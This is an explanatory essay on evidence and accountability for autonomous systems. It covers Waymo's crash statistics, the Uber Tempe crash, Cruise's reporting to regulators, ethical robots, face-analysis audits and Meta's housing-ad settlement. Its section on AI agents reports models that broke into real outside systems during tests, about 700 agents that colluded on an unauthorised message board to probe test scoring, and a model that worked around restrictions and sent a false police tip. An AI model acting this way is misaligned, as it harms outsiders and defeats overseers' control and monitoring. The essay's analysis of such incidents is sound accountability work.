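To show with 95% confidence that autonomous cars cause fewer than 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, they would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. If one person died during the test, the same level of confidence would require about 435 million miles.

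Other questions take even longer to answer:

| What the developer wants to show, with 95% confidence | Miles needed for deaths | Miles needed for reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than for human drivers, if no failure occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million |
| The rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million |
| The rate is 20% lower than for human drivers (with an 80% chance of detecting the difference) | 11 billion | 161 million |

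The calculation also assumes that the car stays the same throughout. A developer that updates the software every few weeks cannot be sure that miles driven with an old version are evidence that the new one is safe.

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe by test-driving them before release. They recommended simulations, tests of particular situations and small pilot services, along with regulations that can change as evidence comes in. They expected some uncertainty to remain even then.

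### What Waymo's record supports

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Alphabet, reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its crashes with police records for human drivers in the same areas, giving more weight to the places where its cars drive most. It counts crashes regardless of who was to blame.

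| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers over the same distance | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 437 | about 80 | 82% |
| Any injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | 82% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Injury to a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |

Waymo publishes these figures itself, but it uses methods from peer-reviewed studies led by its own researchers. An early study covered 7.1 million miles and found 80% fewer injury crashes. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) extended this work to 56.7 million miles and divided the crashes into 11 types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compared the mix of crash types across all companies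 that report driverless crashes to the federal regulator. It does not use mileage, so it cannot show how often the cars crash, but its results are consistent with the reductions in intersection and single-vehicle crashes.

One objection is that Waymo adjusts the human figures upwards, because people don't report an estimated 32% of injury crashes to the police. But without that adjustment, Waymo would still have about 74% fewer injury crashes. A second objection is that the average human driver is a low standard, since the average includes drunk drivers and people in old cars. The insurer Swiss Re, in collaboration with Waymo, studied insurance claims over 25 million miles and found that Waymo had 90% fewer claims for bodily injury than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. This partly answers the objection because it excludes older cars, but the comparison still includes drunk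 and inattentive drivers.

So there is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do on the same city streets, but not yet enough to say the same about deaths, as Waymo acknowledges. The 275 million miles would be enough only if nobody had died, and people have died in crashes involving its cars. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another car. The Waymo was hardly to blame, but the death still counts in the comparison because the human death rate also includes crashes in which one of the drivers did nothing wrong. At the national rate, about three people would die in 271 million miles. Even if Waymo's cars were no safer than that, there would be about a one in five chance of no more than one death. The national rate is also a poor comparison because it includes motorways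 and country roads.

Waymo's results cover surface streets in cities with hardly any snow, so they are not evidence about motorways or winter weather. They also combine many software versions. Waymo now drives millions of miles a week, so it could detect a large rise in injury crashes after an update fairly quickly. But at five million miles a week, it would need just over a year to drive 275 million miles with a single version.

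Crash totals can also miss dangerous behaviour that has not yet hurt anyone, such as illegally passing a school bus. The Austin school district recorded 19 cases of Waymo cars doing this. In one, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street. Waymo issued a recall in December 2025 and said it had already updated the software in every affected car by mid-November. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents came after that. In November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, began investigating whether the update had worked.

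Some people argue that companies should not wait for proof, because human drivers kill people in the meantime. Waymo cites a RAND model in which releasing self-driving cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. This is a good argument if the cars are safer. A company that releases them before it knows they are safer is testing them on other road users, so it needs safeguards for the failures it has not found yet.

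### The Uber crash in Tempe

Uber's safeguards failed on 18 March 2018, when one of its test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. It was night, but the street was lit. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself while an employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

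| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Standing still, or travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still, then travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; the car planned to steer around it |
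| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; the software held back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | The car sounded an alert and began to slow gently |

The sensors detected Herzberg in time, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not work out that she was steadily crossing the road. Uber had also not programmed it to expect pedestrians to cross outside a crosswalk, although Uber's operators routinely encountered people doing so and were trained for it. By the time of the crash, Uber's test cars had driven this 11.2-mile route about 50,000 times, which is about 560,000 miles, or 0.2% of the distance in the RAND calculation.

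Uber had introduced the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision altogether, not merely to make the impact less severe. The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, but Uber's system switched this off whenever it was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no way to choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. Its braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three, compared with 39 in the actual crash.

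These decisions left the operator as the main safeguard. According to her phone records, she was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down for nearly a third of that time, and looked back at the road about one second before impact. The NTSB found that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react in time.

The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, but attributed much of the danger to the company. Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 staff but no safety department and no manager dedicated to safety. In autumn 2017 it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one so that it could test more cars. A camera recorded the operator, but investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed her recordings before the crash. The company knew that operators used their phones, because it had caught 18 doing so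 in the previous year. Robert Sumwalt, the agency's chairman, called the actions of both the car and the operator "symptoms of a deeper problem" (IndustryWeek, *Uber Self-Driving Car Unit's Safety Culture Slammed by NTSB*, 2019).

Public oversight was also weak. Arizona let companies test with an operator on board without applying for permission, and the federal regulator invited them to submit safety assessments but did not require it.

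Uber resumed testing nine months later with two operators in each car and the Volvo's braking left on. It had solved the interference by changing its radars' frequency, so it probably could have kept the Volvo's braking on before the crash if it had given the problem higher priority. Prosecutors did not charge the company. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when a system they had little control over fails. The term only partly fits this operator, because she chose to watch television, but Uber had built a system that depended on her never doing so.

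### Why people supervise reliable machines badly

Investigators of aircraft and industrial accidents had seen the same problem long before driverless cars. They call it automation complacency, meaning that people watch an automated system less carefully than they should, usually because it has worked well so far. The Tempe operator had completed the route 73 times with the software driving, and each uneventful trip gave her more reason to expect another.

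Better software can make a supervised car less safe if it leads the operator to pay less attention. Suppose a car needs help once every 1,000 miles, and its operator, who expects trouble, misses only 1% of these cases. An unhandled failure then occurs once every 100,000 miles. If improved software needs help only once every 10,000 miles, but the operator relaxes and misses 20% of cases, an unhandled failure occurs once every 50,000 miles, twice as often as before.

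An operator who drives 100 miles a day in the improved car will face a real emergency about once every 100 working days, so they will get little practice. The remaining emergencies will tend to be the ones the software handles worst, and the operator may have two seconds to look up, understand the situation and act. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this difficulty in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate a task partly because they consider people unreliable, then ask the same people to watch for the machine's mistakes, a job to which people are particularly ill-suited.

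Telling operators to concentrate is therefore a weak safeguard. Uber already required them to keep their hands above the steering wheel and a foot above the brake. After the crash, it added a camera that sounds a chime and notifies a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds. It also limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, with a break after two. These measures should help, but the camera detects only where operators are looking, and they can watch the road while thinking about something else.

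A company can also design the system so that safety does not depend on a person reacting quickly. Waymo's cars can ask remote staff for information in a confusing situation, but nobody sits behind the wheel ready to brake. This removes the problem of the inattentive operator if the car can cope alone, but the company again faces the difficulty of proving that it can.

Recruiters who supervise a hiring filter have more time to react than a driver, but they can become complacent too. If the first 300 rejections they check look reasonable, they may barely read the next 300. A company could test for this by occasionally placing an application that the filter should clearly have accepted among the rejections and checking whether anyone notices.

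### What Cruise told regulators

Regulators who supervise autonomous systems depend on companies to tell them what happened in an incident. Cruise, a driverless taxi company owned mainly by General Motors, failed to do this properly after a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked but also hit her. The Cruise car stopped, then tried to pull over with the woman trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

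The software had wrongly treated the collision as a side impact. Pulling over is usually sensible after such an impact, because a stationary car can block traffic or cause another crash. Pulling over was dangerous here because the software had lost track of the woman.

Cruise commissioned the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its response. The firm's *Report to the Boards of Directors* (2024) draws on interviews with 88 current and former employees and contractors, and more than 200,000 documents. It found that over 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise met officials on 3 October. Cruise's staff planned to show the officials the full video and let it "speak for itself", but poor internet connections interrupted some of the showings, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud. Cruise's first written report to NHTSA also left it out. The company gave journalists an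 account that ended with the car braking and hitting the woman, and did not correct it after learning that the car had then dragged her.

Quinn Emanuel did not find that Cruise's leaders or employees had set out to deceive regulators. It blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement, a lack of coordination and an "us versus them" attitude towards officials. Staff were preoccupied with showing that the human driver had caused the accident, which was true but not all that regulators needed to know.

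This explanation is plausible, since each of 100 people could easily have assumed that someone else had told the regulator. But Cruise paid for the investigation, and intent is hard to establish from interviews. In November 2024 the company admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to a $500,000 fine. By then California had suspended Cruise's driverless permits, three weeks after the crash, and the chief executive had resigned. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024.

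An incomplete crash report, as in this case, can mislead researchers as well as regulators, because comparisons of driverless cars with human drivers rely on the reports that companies must file. The rules make it hard to hide a serious injury, but a company's description of a crash can still leave out what the car did wrong.

### Building ethical rules into robots

If people supervise machines badly, one alternative is to give a machine rules for judging its own actions. Alan Winfield, who helped to write IEEE's 2016 draft, has built robots that work this way. Before acting, the robot quickly simulates each action it could take, predicts the result for itself and any people nearby, and scores each result. It then takes the action with the best score.

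In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) tested a robot that followed a rule to prevent harm to people, using a second robot in place of a person. The ethical robot reliably moved to stop the second robot from falling into a hole. When two robots standing in for people headed for the hole at once, the ethical robot often hesitated between them, and in 14 of 33 trials it saved neither. The rule to prevent harm was clear, but the researchers had not told the robot whom to help first.

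*The Dark Side of Ethical Robots* (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2016) shows a more basic problem: a small change can make an ethical robot behave unethically. In its experiment, a player has to guess which cup hides a ball, with help from a robot that knows the answer. The robot predicts which cup the player will choose and what will follow, and uses these predictions to steer the player to the right cup. After a small change to how it scored the results, the robot competed with the player or misled them instead.

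A simplified version shows why so little has to change. Suppose the player wins a coin for the right cup and loses one for the wrong cup:

| Robot's action | Result for the player | Score if the robot values the player's gain | Score with the sign reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points to the right cup | Wins a coin | +1 | −1 |
| Does nothing | Breaks even on average | 0 | 0 |
| Points to the wrong cup | Loses a coin | −1 | +1 |

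The helpful robot chooses the first action and the harmful one chooses the third. Both need to work out what the player wants and predict what the player will do. That ability is the difficult part to build, so anyone who builds a helpful robot has also built most of what a harmful one needs. Vanderelst and Winfield support research on ethical robots, but conclude that engineering cannot prevent misuse and that laws are also needed.

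Such a change can happen by accident. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), by Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI, describes a programming error that reversed the sign of the reward while they were training a language model. The model learned to write fluent text that was as offensive as possible. The researchers were asleep at the time and discovered the mistake only when training had finished.

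Many useful technologies can do harm after a small change, so this result is a weak argument against building ethical rules into robots. A robot that tries to avoid hitting people is better than one that doesn't. But a company that certifies such a robot should also control who can alter its scoring and repeat the tests after every update.

### AI agents that reached real systems

AI agents have fewer physical limits than robots, and a company can run hundreds of them at once. In 2026, several agents acted on real systems outside the companies that were testing them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into outside systems during security tests. The instructions described the test environment as a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet.

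Anthropic blamed the models as well as the error, judging that they had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to conceal what they had done. Still, the instructions made the mistake more likely, because a model that believed everything was simulated had little reason to hold back. The tests relied on isolation and the model's own caution as safeguards, and the instructions weakened that caution when the isolation had failed. Uber had similarly switched off the Volvo's braking while relying on an operator it rarely checked.

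OpenAI's tests had failed on a larger scale in July, when its agents attacked Hugging Face. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined the case in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026). It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had taken part in the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

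No person could have watched so many agents closely. If 1,200 agents each take one action a minute, they take 72,000 an hour. A reviewer who spends ten seconds on each action can check 360 an hour, so the company would need 200 reviewers working at once. Companies therefore use software to select which actions people see, and the reviewers face the same long stretches of uneventful monitoring as Uber's operator.

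Late detection was a problem even when the agents did little damage. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes actions that Claude took on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip ended up in spam, and Anthropic considered the overall impact minimal. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". A false lead in a murder case could waste detectives' time or direct suspicion at an innocent person, and the police could not check for such effects until somebody told them.

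Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing these cases, which outsiders might never have discovered. But a company that reports its own incidents decides how hard to look and how to describe what it finds. Unlike driverless car companies, AI developers have no agreed unit, such as the mile, for comparing how often their agents fail. They could count tasks. By the RAND formula, a developer would need about 300,000 tasks without a harmful action to show, with 95% confidence, that such actions occur in fewer than one task in 100,000. That is easier than driving 275 million miles, but tasks differ much more than miles do, and the developer may replace the model within months.

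The tests would also have to resemble real use. After its October review, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This protects outsiders from another configuration error, but the company will learn less from those tests about how its agents behave on the internet, where customers use them.

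## What was different where ethical efforts worked

If vague aims, a lack of deadlines, reviewers who aren't independent and weak penalties help to explain why ethical projects fail, then successful projects should have avoided at least some of these problems. Two cases are a reasonable test of this, because in both, outside pressure changed a product and researchers measured the difference.

| | Face-analysis products | Meta's housing advertisements |
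|---|---|---|
| Measure | Share of faces misclassified, by sex and skin type | Difference between the people who could have seen an ad and those who did, by sex and estimated race |
| Deadline | None for a fix, but the companies knew when the results would become public | Targets that rose in stages until 31 December 2023 |
| Who checked | Researchers who tested the products as customers could | A firm that Meta proposed and paid, with the US government's consent |
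| Consequence of falling short | Bad publicity and an unflattering comparison with rivals | Further action in court |

### The Gender Shades audit

In 2017 several companies sold software that labelled a photographed face as male or female. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, maker of Face++. Gebru worked at Microsoft Research at the time. Lighter-skinned people made up about 80% of one existing test collection and 86% of another, so Buolamwini and Gebru built their own from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in three African and three Nordic countries. A dermatologist made the final decision on each person's skin type.

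Microsoft's software classified 93.7% of the faces correctly overall, but it misclassified 20.8% of darker-skinned women and no lighter-skinned men. The other two products had even higher error rates for darker-skinned women.

The researchers sent the companies their results on 19 December 2017, without naming any company in the paper, and published the names the following February. IBM released a new version after 66 days, and Microsoft and Megvii after about 190. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies that the first audit had not covered:

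| Company | In the first audit | Errors on darker-skinned women, 2017 | Errors on darker-skinned women, 2018 | Errors on all faces, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |

None of the five products misclassified more than 1% of lighter-skinned men in 2018.

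Naming the companies publicly probably caused much of the improvement. IBM and Microsoft both referred to the audit when they announced their new versions, and because it named several competitors at once, a company that did nothing would look worse as soon as another fixed its product. The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody knows how their products would have done in 2017, and they might have improved just as much from a worse start.

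The fix also suited the companies commercially, because it gave customers a better product. Microsoft cut its error rate for darker-skinned women by 19.3 percentage points. They made up 21.3% of the people in the photographs, so that change alone lowered the overall error rate by about 4.1 points (0.213 × 19.3), out of a total fall of 5.7 points. Microsoft didn't have to give up accuracy for anyone else.

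Independent checking mattered. IBM ran its own version of the test and reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, about a fifth of the 17.0% that Raji and Buolamwini measured. IBM counted only the answers in which its software was at least 99% confident, whereas Raji and Buolamwini counted every answer.

### Whether a more accurate product should be used

The audit covered one task, and improvement on it did not show how well face software worked in general. In 2019 the US standards agency NIST tested 189 algorithms on tasks that included checking whether two photographs show the same person. False matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white faces, depending on the algorithm.

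IBM's attempt to collect more varied data also created a privacy problem. The company built a dataset called Diversity in Faces from photographs on Flickr. The photographers had published them under licences that allow reuse, but the people in the pictures had not agreed to help train face recognition. A team testing a hiring filter faces the same conflict between fairness and privacy.

A narrower error gap does not show that anyone should use the product. Police could identify peaceful protesters with a face recognition system that works equally well on everyone, and its accuracy would make the surveillance more effective. Software that sorts every face into male or female will also mislabel some transgender people, even if it performs well on portraits of politicians.

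Companies changed their policies on use only under a different pressure, the protests over racial injustice in June 2020. That month, IBM left the face recognition market, Amazon suspended police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police until a law regulated it. IBM and Microsoft had already reduced their error gaps.

### How Meta changed its housing advertisements

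A landlord can ask Meta to show an advertisement to adults across a city, but Meta's software decides which of them see it. The US Department of Justice sued the company in June 2022, alleging that this software used information related to race and sex, and so discriminated in breach of the Fair Housing Act. Meta settled within a week and agreed to build what it calls the Variance Reduction System. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, describe how it works:

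1. The advertiser marks the ad as a housing ad. Meta identifies the eligible audience, which consists of users who fit the advertiser's criteria and have seen any ad on its platforms in the past 30 days.
2. Meta calculates each group's share of all the ads shown to that audience. This is the share of the housing ad that the group should receive.
3. Once the ad is running, Meta repeatedly compares that figure with the share each group actually receives.
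4. If they differ, the system raises or lowers the ad's bids for particular users to bring the shares closer together.

The difference between the two sets of shares is called the variance:

variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |eligible share − actual share|

Suppose women receive 52% of all ads shown to the eligible audience but 64% of the showings of an ad for a flat. The variance by sex is ½ × (12 + 12), or 12%. To remove it, Meta would have to move 12% of that ad's showings from women to men.

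It does this through the auction that decides which ad a user sees. Each ad's value is its bid multiplied by the estimated chance that the user will respond, plus a score for the ad's quality. Say the flat's ad has a bid of 2, a 5% chance of a response from a certain man, and a quality score of 0.02. Its value is 0.12, so it loses to another ad with a value of 0.13. If the system multiplies the bid by 1.2, the value rises to 0.14 and the man sees the flat's ad.

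The part of the system that adjusts bids does not receive any individual's sex or race. Meta measures the overall variance by sex using the sex users report, and by race using estimates based on surnames and postcodes. Some of those estimates must be wrong, so the figures for race are less reliable.

### The targets and the reviewer's results

The settlement set targets for the share of housing ads that had to stay within a given variance:

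| Largest variance allowed | Ads shown at least 300 times | Ads shown at least 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|
| 10% by sex | 90.2% of ads | 91.7% of ads |
| 5% by sex | 78.3% | 84.5% |
| 10% by estimated race | 80.1% | 81.0% |
| 5% by estimated race | 56.8% | 61.0% |

Meta could reach these levels in stages. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *DOJ Provides Settlement Update with Meta Over Allegedly Discriminatory Housing Advertising Practices* (2023) reports that the main target for sex was 82.6% by the end of April 2023 and 91.7% by the end of December.

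The threat of a trial probably mattered more to Meta than the fine. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms*, Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the most the law allowed but trivial for a company of its size. The department's *Justice Department Secures Groundbreaking Settlement Agreement* explains that if the government had judged Meta's changes inadequate, the agreement would have ended and the lawsuit would have resumed.

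The reviewer, the consultancy Guidehouse, confirmed that Meta met the targets from January to April 2023. It found the same for September to December 2023, when the final targets took effect, and for May to August 2024. Meta also went beyond the settlement by extending the system to ads for jobs and credit, a plan it had announced in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023).

Guidehouse's verification was limited. It recalculated the variance from totals that Meta supplied for each ad, then compared the results with the targets. It ran no test ads and received no information about costs, so it had little way to check whether the totals were right.

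### What Meta could do within the targets

Imana and colleagues point out that Meta could meet the targets without giving anyone a better chance of finding a home. Suppose an ad reaches 600 women and 400 men once each, from an audience that should be half and half. Meta could correct the balance in three ways:

| Correction | Showings to women | Showings to men | Men who see the ad |
|---|---|---|---|
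| Reach 200 more men | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| Show the ad a second time to 200 of the same men | 600 | 600 | 400 |
| Stop showing it to 200 of the women | 400 | 400 | 400 |

The variance falls from 10% to zero each time, but only the first correction helps any men, and the third leaves women worse off.

The targets also count every ad equally, however often it is shown. In a set of 100 ads, 92 might appear 1,000 times each and the other eight a million times each. If only those eight exceed the limit, Meta still meets the 91.7% target, even though they account for nearly 99% of the showings. Imana and colleagues show that the terms allow this, but they don't show that Meta did it.

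They also tested Meta's system by buying pairs of identical ads, one with the system applied and one without. The system reduced variance but raised the advertiser's cost per person reached, so a fixed budget reached fewer people. An alternative method that splits an ad's budget reached more people in every group and cost advertisers less than Meta's method. The extra cost therefore came from Meta's design and was not necessary for fairness.

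So the settlement worked by its own measure, which most ethical commitments in AI have not been shown to do. It is less clear how much it helped people looking for homes, because nobody was required to count how many saw a suitable ad or how many moved.

The agreement has probably ended. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement* gives 27 June 2026 as the end of court oversight. The department's case page, last updated in January 2025, lists five reviewer's reports, the latest covering the period to August 2024. These reports do not show whether Meta met the targets in the final two years or whether it has kept the system since oversight was due to end.

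### What persuades companies to act

The two cases differ in what moved the companies. Microsoft, IBM and Megvii responded to publicity and competition, while Meta responded to a lawsuit. In their review of 161 studies, Deng and colleagues identify four arguments that practitioners consider useful for winning support from managers:

- Regulation. Staff can present the work as a condition of selling in a market instead of an optional extra. This works best in companies that already have strong legal and compliance departments.
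- Customer demand. Two of the studies, from 2024 and 2025, describe teams that got support for making AI decisions explainable once customers visibly asked for it.
- Lower effort. Managers agree more readily if a tool fits into the way a team already builds and tests its products.
- Long-term profit. Responsible work may protect a company's reputation, keep customers' trust and prevent expensive legal trouble.

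Laws can influence companies before they take effect, because companies that expect scrutiny write policies and hire staff in advance. The EU's repeated delays could weaken this influence if companies begin to expect another postponement.

Customer demand helps only if the customer wants what the affected people need. An employer may ask why a hiring filter ranked one applicant above another, but has less reason to ask how many qualified women it rejected.

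Deng and colleagues warn against relying too much on profit to justify ethical work. Practitioners in many of the studies thought this argument more likely to produce surface-level compliance than real change. Some companies adopted fairness tools mainly for public relations, and others followed ethical practices only where these suited the business. A manager who accepts fairness testing only to protect the brand has no reason to continue if a press release would protect it for less money.

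The face-analysis case is a partial exception because commercial pressure produced a real improvement, but outsiders had chosen the measure and repeated the test. If customers had seen only IBM's own figure of 3.5%, the company would have had much less reason to keep working on the problem.

The review mostly collects practitioners' accounts of what persuades their managers, so it does not show which of the four arguments works best. A manager who approves a budget after hearing about regulation might have approved it anyway.

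### Outside assessors inside AI laboratories

Two leading laboratories have begun to let outsiders examine their work from within. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six staff of the non-profit METR would have access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announced agreements with METR and three other organisations that test AI models or study their internal workings.

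| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Assessors | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each organisation |
| Publication | Anthropic cannot veto their reports | The assessors publish independently |
| What the company can hold back | It can require narrow redactions | It can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

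Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

These assessors could see things that Guidehouse could not. Someone with an employee's access might learn that staff had raised a concern about a model, and ask how the concern was handled. The limits on publication could still matter a good deal. A laboratory that may redact even one number could remove the one showing how often a safeguard failed, and a report that comes out two months late may describe a model that millions of people already use.

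Anthropic compares its assessors to the examiners that regulators place inside large banks. But those examiners work for an authority that can order a bank to change its behaviour, whereas METR can only publish its findings. Neither announcement sets a numerical target that a model must meet or a penalty for ignoring the assessors' advice.

Deng and colleagues also caution that an evaluation is not truly independent when a company funds or commissions it, because the company chooses what to have assessed and controls the terms. This applies to Guidehouse's work for Meta. The embedded assessors also warrant some caution, because they depend on the laboratories for access even if they take no money from them. They may hesitate to word a report harshly if they expect to need the same access next year.

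It is too early to know what effect the assessors will have, since the first of these arrangements was less than two months old in early December 2026. Better evidence would be a laboratory delaying a launch or changing a safeguard because of an assessor's finding, particularly if the change was expensive.

### Whether these successes would transfer

Both successes had narrow aims, which may be partly why we know about them. Researchers can show that an error rate fell from 20.8% to 1.5%, and they can count injury crashes involving Waymo's cars, but they would struggle to show that a company had become more respectful of human dignity. Some broader efforts may have worked without leaving such evidence, so we cannot conclude from these two successes that only measurable aims succeed.

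In both successes, someone outside the company knew the measured result, and the company had something to lose if it was bad. A precise measure is not enough by itself. New York City's Local Law 144 had an exact formula and required an audit every year, but the city hardly enforced it. A deadline and a legal penalty do not seem strictly necessary, because the face-analysis companies improved without them.

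Even a narrow aim can be hard to check in other products. Buolamwini and Gebru had the same access to the face-analysis software as any developer, and could determine each politician's sex from names, titles and photographs. Someone auditing a hiring filter may need the vendor's permission to use it, and cannot look up which applicants would have been good at the job.

An auditor with access could send the filter pairs of invented applications that are identical except for the applicant's sex. This would show whether the filter treats the same application differently when it comes from a woman, but not whether it penalises career breaks, which more women than men have taken, because both applications in a pair would have the same career history.
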